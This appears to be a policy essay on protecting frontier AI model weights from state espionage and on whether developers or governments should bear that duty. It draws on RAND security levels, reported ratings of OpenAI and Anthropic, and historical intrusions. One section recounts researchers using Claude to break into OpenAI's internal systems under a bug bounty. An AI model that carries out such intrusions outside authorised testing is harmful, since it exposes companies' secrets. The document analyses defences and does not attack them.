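Governments also have expertise, some of which companies can buy. Government test teams use secret intelligence about foreign spies' methods to imitate them, and can work for much longer than commercial teams. Mitch and colleagues cite a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network, compared with the two or three months typical of a private test. But these teams are short of staff, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Governments also know how to stop computers from leaking faint signals that a nearby spy can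 read. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, standards rarely require enough protection against such leaks.

AI developers have begun to hire people with intelligence experience. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A former intelligence officer can teach a company how spies recruit sources, but cannot bring the agency's informants, wiretaps or powers of arrest.

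None of these powers replaces the company's own defenses. A government that learns of a planned theft still needs the company to fix the vulnerability, and it cannot limit how much data leaves a server it does not run. Stopping a top-tier state attacker probably takes both government powers and company defenses, as RAND indicated when it wrote of "assistance".

### Governments lose secrets too

The US government has failed to protect some of its own most valuable secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which managed federal employment records, disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check files of about 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The files included forms in which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, relatives and foreign contacts.

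A foreign service could use those details to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. If AI researchers apply for clearances, they will hand over similar details, and the database that stores this information will become a target. Vetting can therefore make it harder for spies to recruit staff at one company, but if the database leaks, they will have a better list of people to approach.

The second theft hit an agency with far stronger security. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, released in April 2017, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Within months, criminals and states used it to spread two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Nobody has publicly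 established how the group got the tools.

The NSA had known about the Windows flaw for years and kept it secret for its own operations. Microsoft could fix it only shortly before the tool that exploited it became public. An intelligence agency that a company depends on for warnings may sometimes prefer to leave a flaw unfixed.

These cases show that moving a secret into government hands does not make it safe, but not that government protection is useless. The personnel office was a civilian agency with notoriously weak defenses, so we can infer little from its failure about a purpose-built SL5 site. Hacking tools are small files and take much less time to copy unnoticed than a leading model's weights. Successful thefts also become public far more often than failed ones, so a list of famous leaks cannot show how many attempts an agency has stopped.

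### The argument that states will steal the models anyway

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, cited weak corporate security as a reason to publish model weights. Meta was releasing its Llama 3.1 models for anyone to download, and critics worried that China would benefit. Zuckerberg replied in an open letter that America's adversaries were excellent at espionage, that a model could fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were far from making such a theft difficult. He argued that keeping models closed would therefore leave them in the hands of a few large companies and hostile states, while American startups and universities went without.

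The image of weights leaving on a thumb drive omits the difficult part of the theft, which is getting the file onto the drive. A large portable drive can hold the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. But a company can stop most employees from ever handling the file directly. IAPS concludes instead that the size of the weights makes them easier to protect. It calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and they are harder to smuggle out than an idea.

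The argument also treats a possible theft as if it had the same effect as publication. Stealing a model takes time and money and may fail. If it succeeds, one state has a copy and good reasons to keep it to itself. Publishing the weights gives them to every state, criminal and terrorist group at once for free. Even if theft by China were certain, this difference would still matter for a model that helps beginners make biological weapons.

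Zuckerberg was describing how companies behaved in 2024, and someone else could see the same facts as a reason to improve security. Nevo is similarly pessimistic about existing defenses and proposes a national effort to strengthen them. If a model is safe to publish, the benefits to startups and universities may well justify publishing it, even if theft is not inevitable.

Zuckerberg was more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote in a letter about superintelligence that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A company that withholds its most capable models on safety grounds can no longer argue that theft makes secrecy pointless, because withholding them protects people only if the company can prevent their theft.

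### Does AI help the defender or the spy?

AI that finds software flaws could help companies fix their own systems, but it could also help intelligence services break into them. The UK AI Security Institute's test in December 2026 showed how good models had become at attacking a network that nobody was defending, but not what happens when the defender has the same model.

A leading developer can search its own code for vulnerabilities with its newest model months before anyone outside can use that model, an advantage few other companies have. A foreign intelligence service has to rely on public models with safeguards, open-weight models some months behind, or models built in its own country. If the service steals the new model, the developer also loses this advantage.

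Whether finding more flaws is enough depends heavily on how a company arranges its defenses. Suppose an intelligence service knows 20 flaws in a company's systems, any one of which is enough to reach the weights. If the company's AI finds and fixes 90 percent of flaws, independently of which ones the service knows, there is still an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 survives.

Now suppose the company has four independent layers of security, as SL4 requires, with five of the 20 flaws in each. The service needs a working flaw in every layer, so its chance falls to about 3 percent. But the layers help much less if the AI finds only half of the flaws, because the service's chance is then back up to 88 percent.

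The company's real odds are probably worse than 3 percent. A top-tier service stockpiles flaws that others have failed to find, and the company's AI may miss them too. Any flaw the AI does find must still be fixed, which is harder when it lies in a supplier's product or in a standard that the whole internet uses.

In late 2026, for example, unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). In response, both companies moved up their switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, to early 2027, according to Betz's *OpenAI, Anthropic accelerate encryption overhaul to 2027* (2026). The developers' own models gave them an early warning, but the companies still need months to replace their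 encryption, and the new encryption cannot protect messages that a foreign service has already recorded and may later learn to read.

AI that fixes software also does little against methods that do not depend on software flaws. Of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists, 18 involve spies, break-ins, tampered supplies, or unusual ways of eavesdropping on a network or getting into it. As software gets harder to break, a top-tier state attacker will probably rely more on recruiting employees and tampering with equipment. Companies most need a government's help against those methods.

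## Have developers done what is within their own reach?

If only a government can stop a top-tier state attacker, a company has a good excuse for failing to do so, but not for failing to stop weaker attackers. RAND's SL3 is the security level meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A company can buy or build most of what SL3 requires, so a developer below that level has not done all it could.

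This matters for defense against states too, because an intelligence service that finds an easy way in can save its zero-days for another target. A developer also makes a more convincing case for government help once it has dealt with the attacks it can handle alone. There is little public evidence on whether developers have done this, and nearly all of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The December 2026 security ratings

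On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the newspaper's sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its requests for comment.

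Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. Without that access, a reviewer cannot check who can open a file or whether anyone reads the security alarms. RAND may therefore have rated Anthropic too low because it did not know about secret defenses, or too high because it could not see weaknesses that an inspection would reveal. Anthropic's objection is a good reason to treat the rating as approximate, but it doesn't show that the rating should be higher.

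The phrase "at or just below" also leaves open the most important question, which is whether a developer has reached SL3. Only a developer that has can reasonably say that the remaining work is much harder, because it has done roughly what RAND thinks will stop criminals and insiders. A developer just below SL3 may lack a single measure or a dozen, and a crime syndicate may be able to exploit what is missing.

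Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security practices, was more definite. She told the Financial Times that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that experts had been warning about this for years. According to her Just Security profile, Rosen spent a decade in the US government, including at the White House National Security Council, and now heads Oxford University's program on cyber and technology policy.

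Anthropic's own policy makes Rosen's judgment plausible. Despite the similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, because it doesn't cover threats from employees who can access the systems that process model weights. Anthropic may protect itself against those employees better than it promises to. But a company that did only what ASL-3 requires would fall short of SL3, which outsiders can tell without seeing its internal systems.

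Rosen says in Mehta that to improve their security, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Some of these measures are much harder than others. Restricting employees' access is a normal part of SL3, but RAND asks for a fully isolated network only at SL5. Rosen also wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialized expertise, so even this critic does not expect them to secure their systems alone.

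Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations for the NSA and served in the White House as a deputy national security adviser, put more of the blame on the companies. She said they "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to. She also saw a mismatch between how they talk about the risks of AI and how much they spend on cybersecurity. A shortage of skilled staff or time might explain a failure by Anthropic to reach SL3, but a shortage of money cannot, because the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public.

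Such warnings go back to at least April 2025, when TIME described a report that found neither AI developers nor existing data centers were secure enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. Insiders also warned in the report that developers struggled with basic security. Developers may have improved a great deal since then, even if they still can't stop a state. A company that had moved from SL1 to SL3 would still be vulnerable to one.

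### What Anthropic has said about its own security

Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports on how its models could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to prevent this. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), it rated the risk as low or very low in all four categories it examined.

In its summary of that edition, Anthropic lists controls against the theft of weights under only one category, in which a model helps individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For automated research, which Anthropic warns could disrupt the balance of power between nations, it lists monitoring of the models' research abilities and checks for dangerous goals. Yet a state with its own laboratories would probably most want to steal a model that can automate research. This gap suggests that Anthropic was thinking about theft mainly as a way for small groups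 to get dangerous help. It does not mean that the model is unprotected, because the same controls protect a model whatever the thief wants it for.

Anthropic was more candid in its August risk report. By Faisal's account, it said its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It called both sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, meets that bar, and that it is investing heavily to meet it.

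Mehta describes the August statement more narrowly, as an admission that Anthropic's security could not counter sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. A company can admit that it could not stop an attacker and still argue that it does not need to, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it gives up that argument if it says its security is "not good enough" for a model.

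If Anthropic now believes that its security is inadequate even for Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3, its earlier reason for excluding these two groups of attackers was wrong, or at least no longer applies. The groups have hardly changed since then, so the change is in Anthropic's judgment of whether it can safely exclude them.

Anthropic is a good source on its own weaknesses because it has little reason to exaggerate them, but it knows less about its rivals' security. The reported rating of OpenAI supports Anthropic's claim that no developer meets the standard, but it doesn't show that none could. If every developer fears falling behind, all of them may stop short of a standard that each could meet.

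Whether the shared failure is reassuring depends on how one measures risk. In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses both the risk its models add on top of the risk from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. By the first measure, a stolen Anthropic model adds little risk if the thief could steal an equally good one elsewhere. By the second, weak security across the industry increases the risk, because a state can choose among several developers and needs to breach only one.

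### The Hacktron intrusion into OpenAI

In July 2026, three security researchers in India broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems with the help of Claude, a model made by its rival Anthropic. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that they work for a small firm called Hacktron. They disclosed the intrusion in September. They had a kind of permission through OpenAI's bug bounty program, in which the company pays outsiders to find flaws and promises not to pursue them for doing so.

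The researchers reached OpenAI's discussion forum and at least one employee's ChatGPT account, and through these gained access to the company's private code. All of it took less than 72 hours, the firm wrote in a post quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

The researchers did not get any model weights. 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, cites people familiar with OpenAI's systems who say the code repository contains the company's algorithmic secrets but should not contain weights. The researchers could read files there and propose changes. They say they stopped when they realized how sensitive the material was. By then they had proposed one change to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept.

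OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 and says it has fixed the problems. It reviewed its records and found "limited" reading of code changes and of information about its private repositories. The supplier of the forum software fixed the flaw in its product on the day it learned of it. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that after this intrusion and the Hugging Face incident the company carried out a serious security audit, and found and fixed some serious problems.

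In one respect the episode reflects well on OpenAI, which invited outsiders to look for flaws, responded promptly and paid them. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, did not think OpenAI had been careless. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) reports him as saying that anyone can now use such tools for $200 a month, and that if this could happen to OpenAI, it could happen to any company. "Anyone" may be an overstatement, since the researchers began with a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to approved security professionals.

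Even so, it is worrying that Hacktron needed only three people and three days. A system at RAND's SL3 should withstand ten experienced professionals working for several months with $1 million. Hacktron's success does not prove that OpenAI is below SL3, because RAND's levels concern weights, which may be much better defended. But Hacktron had far fewer resources than an ordinary crime syndicate, and it could still read research secrets that are valuable to a state with its own laboratories and chips. A hostile team would have kept reading without telling OpenAI.

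The timing suggests that a defense can become outdated quickly. The researchers' first attempts with Claude failed. That evening Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and the researchers succeeded the next day. One success isn't enough to show how much the new model contributed. But a developer that tests its systems once a year, against the models available at the time, may not notice when a newer model makes them vulnerable.

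Keeping a minor service such as a discussion forum well apart from the company's most sensitive code is ordinary security work. It does not require secret intelligence or a special building, and OpenAI could have done it without the government's help.

### Could cloud companies' staff steal Anthropic's weights?

Developers also depend on the security of other companies. Anthropic runs its models partly on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own AI models. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong argued that Anthropic was probably violating version 2.2 of its policy, then in force, by leaving its weights exposed to these companies' staff.

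Under ASL-3, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attempts by corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that cloud company employees can physically reach the machines that process the weights and, with their executives' support, could avoid supervision. Habryka thought even a mildly sophisticated team could obtain the unencrypted weights if given unlimited access to a typical rack of these machines while it was running.

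The first dispute was over whom the policy covers. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined by their access to "systems that process model weights". An Anthropic employee, speaking personally, initially suggested that some people at partner companies met this definition. Habryka replied that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read it that way, and that this reading would exclude perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect 50 to 100.

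The employee then explained that they had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking colleagues, they did not know why the policy referred to systems instead. The two readings lead to different promises:

| Person | If access to the machines counts | If only authorized access to weights counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher with permission to use the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
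| Cloud employee with permission to use the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud employee who can reach the machines but has no such permission | Out of scope | In scope |

The number of people matters because a spy needs to recruit only one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a one in 10,000 chance of agreeing to help a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one agrees is about 1 percent with 100 people and about 22 percent with 2,500. Not everyone who agrees could succeed, but a company cannot estimate this risk unless it can say which group it means.

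The narrower reading makes Anthropic's promise stronger but harder to keep. Habryka pointed out that if cloud staff without permission are in scope, Anthropic must be highly protected against them. The employee had the impression that it was, but did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security, and the judgment was not theirs to make. They also thought that, for models of that ability, the main danger came from individuals and small terrorist groups, so stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough.

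Another reply defended the cloud companies' technology, arguing that people near a machine cannot necessarily read what is on it. Amazon's Nitro System, for example, has no mechanism that lets Amazon staff of any rank read a customer's data. The restriction is built into the hardware, so a manager cannot waive it. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

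Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such hardware. Anthropic had published a paper on what a data center would need to stay secure under physical attack, and Habryka took this as a sign that existing data centers do not meet those requirements. The exchange ended without agreement.

The two sides partly had different thieves in mind. Amazon designed its system to stop individual operators, and the independent review is good evidence that a curious or bribed technician would have great difficulty getting past it. The review is weaker evidence that the system would stop a team of specialists who can take a machine apart with their employer's support. But a cloud company that organized such a theft would risk prosecution and the loss of its other customers' trust, so it has a strong reason not to try.

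A foreign intelligence service has no such business to lose. It could recruit a technician to get physical access and supply the specialists itself, and neither the technician's manager nor Anthropic would know. The policy excluded every insider compromised by a state, so if cloud staff count as insiders, this attack would be out of scope too.

Anthropic could not reasonably redesign Amazon's hardware, but it could easily have defined its terms, and it could require its partners to let someone inspect the machines.

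### The improvements Anthropic has promised by July 2027

Anthropic has made real progress. It limits outgoing data, requires a second person's approval for access to model weights, and has built a prototype of an isolated research environment. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a second prototype, which runs on live systems and checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would help the company notice if someone secretly replaced or altered the model.

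Anthropic began attaching a digital signature to all the model text that passes between its internal systems, so that each system can check where the text came from and whether anything has changed it. The signatures defend against tampering, which limits on outgoing data do not prevent. They have already revealed one extremely rare fault, which turned out to be harmless.

Anthropic aims, by January 1, 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or models. This would help defend against employees with access to weights, whose treatment is the clearest difference between ASL-3 and SL3. If the monitoring works, Anthropic will find it harder to justify leaving these employees out of scope.

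Anthropic's broadest goal is still to complete most of its list of security improvements by July 2027, because it says security depends on the weakest link. In October it added the physical security of data centers and the security of the platforms its models run on to that goal. It says these matter more as it builds its own data centers and uses more "bare-metal" machines, which it runs without a cloud company's software layer. Anthropic will then be responsible for some of the protection that its defenders credited to the cloud companies.

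This is the right kind of work for a company near SL3, and Anthropic put basic security first by prioritizing it over the isolation trial. But if security depends on the weakest link, completing most of the list may not be enough. A company that finished 45 of 50 improvements would have done a great deal, but a spy would look for the other five. Outsiders cannot tell whether the items Anthropic intends to leave until last are the least important or the most difficult.

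The deadline also falls several months after early 2027, when Anthropic thinks its systems might already be able to automate the work of top research teams.

In the meantime, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness because attackers adapt. That is honest, since no company can know what attackers will be able to do next year. But Anthropic could keep this promise while its models became easier to steal, if new AI tools improved attackers' methods faster than the company improved its defenses.

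### What outsiders can check

Anthropic keeps its full roadmap of security improvements private, which is a sensible way to hide unfixed weaknesses. But every full-time employee can read it, so a state that has recruited one of them probably can too. The secrecy is therefore more useful against criminals than against a top-tier state attacker, and it also keeps out independent experts who might find mistakes in the roadmap.

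Anthropic could also reveal much more without helping anyone break in. If it let RAND or another qualified reviewer inspect its systems and then published only the overall security level, a thief would learn little that the Financial Times has not already reported. Such a review would answer the company's complaint about the December ratings. OpenAI could do the same and have the reviewer confirm that it has fixed the problems its own audit found.

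Both companies have recently become interested in admitting independent evaluators. Anthropic has committed to embedding some inside the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders normally get. By December 15, 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support this, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. It has not committed to letting them test its defenses against theft. If it did, the evaluators could check whether it had reached SL3, including at its cloud partners, and report the result without revealing how a thief might get in.

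## Who should bear the duty when a state attacks a private company?

A developer could fix every weakness within its control and still lose its model to a top-tier state attacker. Being unable to prevent that excuses the developer only from a duty to stop the attack alone. The claim that "only governments can stop states" sounds like an argument about duty because few people would blame a company for failing to do the impossible.

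A developer that cannot stop an attack by a top-tier state may still have to take partial precautions, ask for help, or refrain from building what it cannot protect. Similarly, neighbors can expect a householder who cannot put out a large fire to install a smoke alarm, call the fire department promptly, and not keep barrels of gasoline in the basement.

Partial precautions have some value even against an attacker who eventually succeeds. A spy who needs two years gets an older model than one who needs two weeks, and a developer that notices the theft can warn others.

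A developer that wants government help protecting an unreleased model has to tell officials what it is building, because they cannot help protect a model they have never heard of. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than US national security leaders do.

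### The case for the state

Governments have always been responsible for defending their people against foreign powers, and taxpayers already fund armies and intelligence services to do it. The law also forbids companies to strike back at foreign hackers, so it seems unfair to leave companies to face them alone.

Stopping a theft benefits the whole country, including people who never buy anything from the developer. The government benefits too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, US security agencies depend on AI they do not own and cannot replicate.

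US regulators once accepted this reasoning for another dangerous industry. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission ruled that a company applying to build a nuclear reactor did not have to design it to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States. An opponent of two reactors planned near Miami had argued that Cuba might attack them. A federal court upheld the rule the following year.

The nuclear rule supports AI developers less than it first appears to. Regulators later required reactor operators to defend against a ground assault by trained, armed attackers with help from an insider, so the exemption did not cover every serious attack. A public authority also examined the risks and decided where the company's duty ended, whereas AI developers have decided for themselves which attackers fall outside their duty. The authority could refuse to license a reactor it considered unsafe.

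The argument from shared benefits is mainly about who should pay. If the whole country benefits when a developer isolates its network, taxpayers may owe the developer some of the cost, but the developer still has to do the work.

### The case for the company

A developer decides how capable a model to train, how many copies to keep and who may use them. These choices create what a foreign intelligence service would try to steal. The developer also earns the profits. If the public bears most of the harm from a theft, the developer has a reason to take more risk than it would if it bore that harm itself.

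The AI developer controls the systems that a spy must get through. An intelligence agency cannot replace a private company's badly designed login system or remove an employee's unnecessary access to the model weights.

A developer that loses a dangerous model endangers people who had no say in how it was guarded. In this way it resembles a laboratory that stores a deadly virus, whose neighbors would expect good locks even though breaking in is a crime. One might object that a jeweler also creates a target for thieves, and nobody blames the jeweler for a robbery. But a jeweler who leaves the safe open mainly loses the shop's own property.

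The argument for making the state responsible is strongest for spying on foreign intelligence services and punishing them, while the argument for making the company responsible is strongest for running its own systems. Neither argument shows that one side should bear the whole duty, so it makes more sense to assign responsibility for each security measure separately.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

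The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that, other things being equal, the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the expected harm.

The company controls who has access to its model weights. Suppose 400 employees have standing access but only 80 need it, and removing access for the other 320 would cause delays that cost the company $3 million a year. A government agency could instead watch those 320 people for signs that a foreign service had recruited them. At $50,000 a person, this would cost $16 million a year and leave their access in place. The company should therefore remove the unneeded access itself.

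The government controls whether job applicants can be checked against secret intelligence records. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people a year and each check costs the government $2,000, for a total of $2 million. Private investigators might charge $20,000 a person, or $20 million, and would still miss a spy known only from a secret source. The government should therefore run these checks, though the company has to supply the names and respond to the results.

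OpenAI has asked governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The request fits this division well because each group can do its share without first getting access to someone else's computers.

The principle has limits, though. Applying it requires reasonable cost estimates, and Anthropic has not published how much research time its isolated prototype took. The principle can also justify asking the government to perform a check and the company to pay for it.

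Courts usually apply such a principle by making the responsible party pay for the harm afterward. This works poorly for a stolen model. The harm may occur years later in another country, victims may be unable to trace it to the theft, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns. A rule requiring precautions would give the company a more reliable reason to take them.

### Google's response to the 2009 intrusion

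On January 12, 2010, Google announced that it had detected a sophisticated attack from China the previous month. The hackers had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google found that they had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and it began notifying them.

Besides repairing its systems, Google said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing its search engine in the country. In March it redirected users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. It also began redesigning its internal network so that computers would no longer be trusted just because they were on it.

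Google asked for help too. The Washington Post reported that Google was arranging for the NSA to help analyze the attack. A privacy group later sued for records of the arrangement, but a court let the agency refuse to confirm or deny that it had any. The US secretary of state asked China for an explanation, and China denied responsibility.

The New York Times reported that Google's engineers had also gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected the attackers were using, and had found evidence there of attacks on other companies. A company might want to go beyond its own network to find such evidence. Governments restrict this because the computer's owner may be another victim, and a mistaken accusation could start a dispute between states.

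Microsoft could have prevented one part of the attack more easily than Google or the government. The hackers used a zero-day flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Microsoft had learned of the flaw the previous September and released a fix nine days after Google's announcement. Google could have limited the damage by designing its network differently, but only Microsoft could repair the browser for everyone.

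### Microsoft's preventable intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The attackers had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign digital passes to its services, so they could forge passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016. It stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic system for replacing them. A second flaw allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to open government accounts as well.

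The State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft. The department's staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, and the alert relied on detailed records that the department paid Microsoft extra for.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, investigated and concluded in its 2024 report that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It criticized Microsoft's security culture and found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The board also reported that Google had linked the hackers to the group behind the 2009 attack.

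Microsoft first responded that "no organization is immune to cyberattack from well-resourced adversaries", much as AI developers say that nobody can fully stop a state. But in June 2024 its president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The board's finding is strong evidence that a state's involvement is not an excuse in itself, because the attack, though carried out by a capable state, succeeded partly because of ordinary mistakes at Microsoft.

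### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

The board could judge Microsoft against rivals that already replaced their keys automatically. AI developers have no rival that already provides protection at RAND's SL5. An investigator could therefore use the Microsoft case to fault a developer for neglecting a common precaution, but not for failing to invent a new defense.

AI developers may also face a more determined attacker. The board showed that better practice would have stopped this intrusion, but it did not show that better practice would have stopped a state willing to spend ten more years and $1 billion on another route to the same mailboxes.

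Other differences put a heavier duty on AI developers. Microsoft could cancel its stolen key, but a developer cannot cancel a stolen model. Microsoft's customers could also pay for better logs or switch providers. People whom a stolen model might harm don't have those options. Google could respond to China by giving up business there, which an AI developer that doesn't operate in China cannot do.

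A theft from an AI developer might also receive less scrutiny. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

### The 2026 proposals to share the duty

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) make the bluntest claim that the duty is public. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on November 30, they argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Feldman's Just Security profile lists earlier work as a government AI engineer and a plan to spend part of a summer with OpenAI's legal policy team.

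OpenAI would certainly gain if the government paid for more of its security. But if security is not a private business decision, the proposal would also stop developers from deciding alone that defending against a foreign intelligence service is out of scope, or that protection would slow their research too much.

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, thinks no private company can match a state's capabilities and intelligence. His 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, proposes a "security compact" with duties for both government and developers. The government would share secret warnings, help vet staff and investigate incidents. Developers would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring and their suppliers' security.

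Feith uses the case of Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, to explain why punishment is not enough. Ding was secretly setting up a company in China when he took more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential documents about AI. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The government did its part by prosecuting, but the documents had already left the company.

Anthropic (2026) accepts a legal duty for developers in the policy framework it published in June. The duty would fall on companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

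| Subject | What Anthropic accepts for developers | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Security program | Protect weights, training systems and internal processes against outsiders and insiders | Review detailed documents about the program |
| Testing | Run regular simulated attacks and report the kinds of weakness found | Support trials in which agencies run such attacks, alone or with the developer |
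| Theft of weights | Report it within 15 days of discovery | Share reports with relevant agencies and keep them exempt from public records laws |
| Distillation | Watch for it | Create channels for reporting it to the authorities and other developers |
| Threat intelligence | Share what it learns | Share warnings in return, and protect companies legally when they exchange information |

Anthropic writes in the framework that a model "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied", and names sophisticated state actors among those likely to steal one. It therefore does not claim that defending against states is someone else's responsibility. It would also require protection from insiders, without the exceptions that its own ASL-3 standard allows.

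The proposal is weaker on how much security is enough. The security program would be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but Anthropic does not say which attackers it must stop. Anthropic does not even include RAND's SL4, which its own policy recommends to the industry for some highly capable models.

The penalties have a similar gap. Anthropic proposes fining developers for skipping required evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework or failing to report incidents, but does not list weak security as an offense. A developer that lied about its defenses could face a penalty more easily than one that admitted its defenses were poor. A regulator might still act if an independent evaluator found that the company's deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

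### The case against relying on governments

Some critics doubt that governments would defend companies well. *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on technology in the United States and China, who points out that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". A developer may have offices, suppliers and data centers in several countries, and no single government has authority over them all.

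A developer may hesitate to reveal its weaknesses to a government agency that is also a customer and can cancel its contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to help protect leading AI systems. It also directs them to obtain the most advanced models without delay and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

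Giving the government access to AI models can also create new places to steal them from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* warns that opening unreleased models to the whole government would needlessly expose them to theft, and recommends limiting access to vetted teams with security missions.

These are good reasons for a company to keep strong defenses of its own and for Congress to limit what agencies may demand. But the company still has no spy service or power to make arrests. If government help is unreliable, a developer should be more cautious about building a model whose safety depends on that help.

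### What help have US agencies given?

The US government has issued advice and ordered agencies to offer more help, but there is less public evidence that developers have received it.

| Date | Step | What it offers developers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Congress tells the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by states | Advice, with voluntary cooperation |
| March 2026 | The NSA publishes guidance on risks in the AI supply chain | Advice on data, models, software, hardware and outside services |
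| June 2026 | The president orders agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days | Possibly threat intelligence, joint testing, staff vetting and help with data centers |
| September 2026 | The NSA, CISA and FBI warn about distillation by Chinese companies | Details of six companies and their methods |

The NSA already had an AI Security Center, which aims to defend the nation's AI through collaboration informed by intelligence. The December 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), gave the agency the more specific task of identifying weaknesses that a state could use to steal or sabotage advanced AI, and strategies for preventing and recovering from such attacks. The section sets no deadline and requires nothing of developers.

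A 2025 bill in the US Congress would have had the NSA describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government environment, but the section that became law does not include this requirement. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) summarizes the NSA's March guidance, which concerns weaknesses that components can introduce into AI systems generally. The guidance is useful against tampering but provides only a small part of what a developer needs to stop a spy.

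The June memorandum comes closest to what developers need. It allows for joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", and for the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive. The 120-day deadline passed by the end of October. An order to form partnerships does not show how many companies joined, or whether anyone vetted an employee or prevented a theft as a result.

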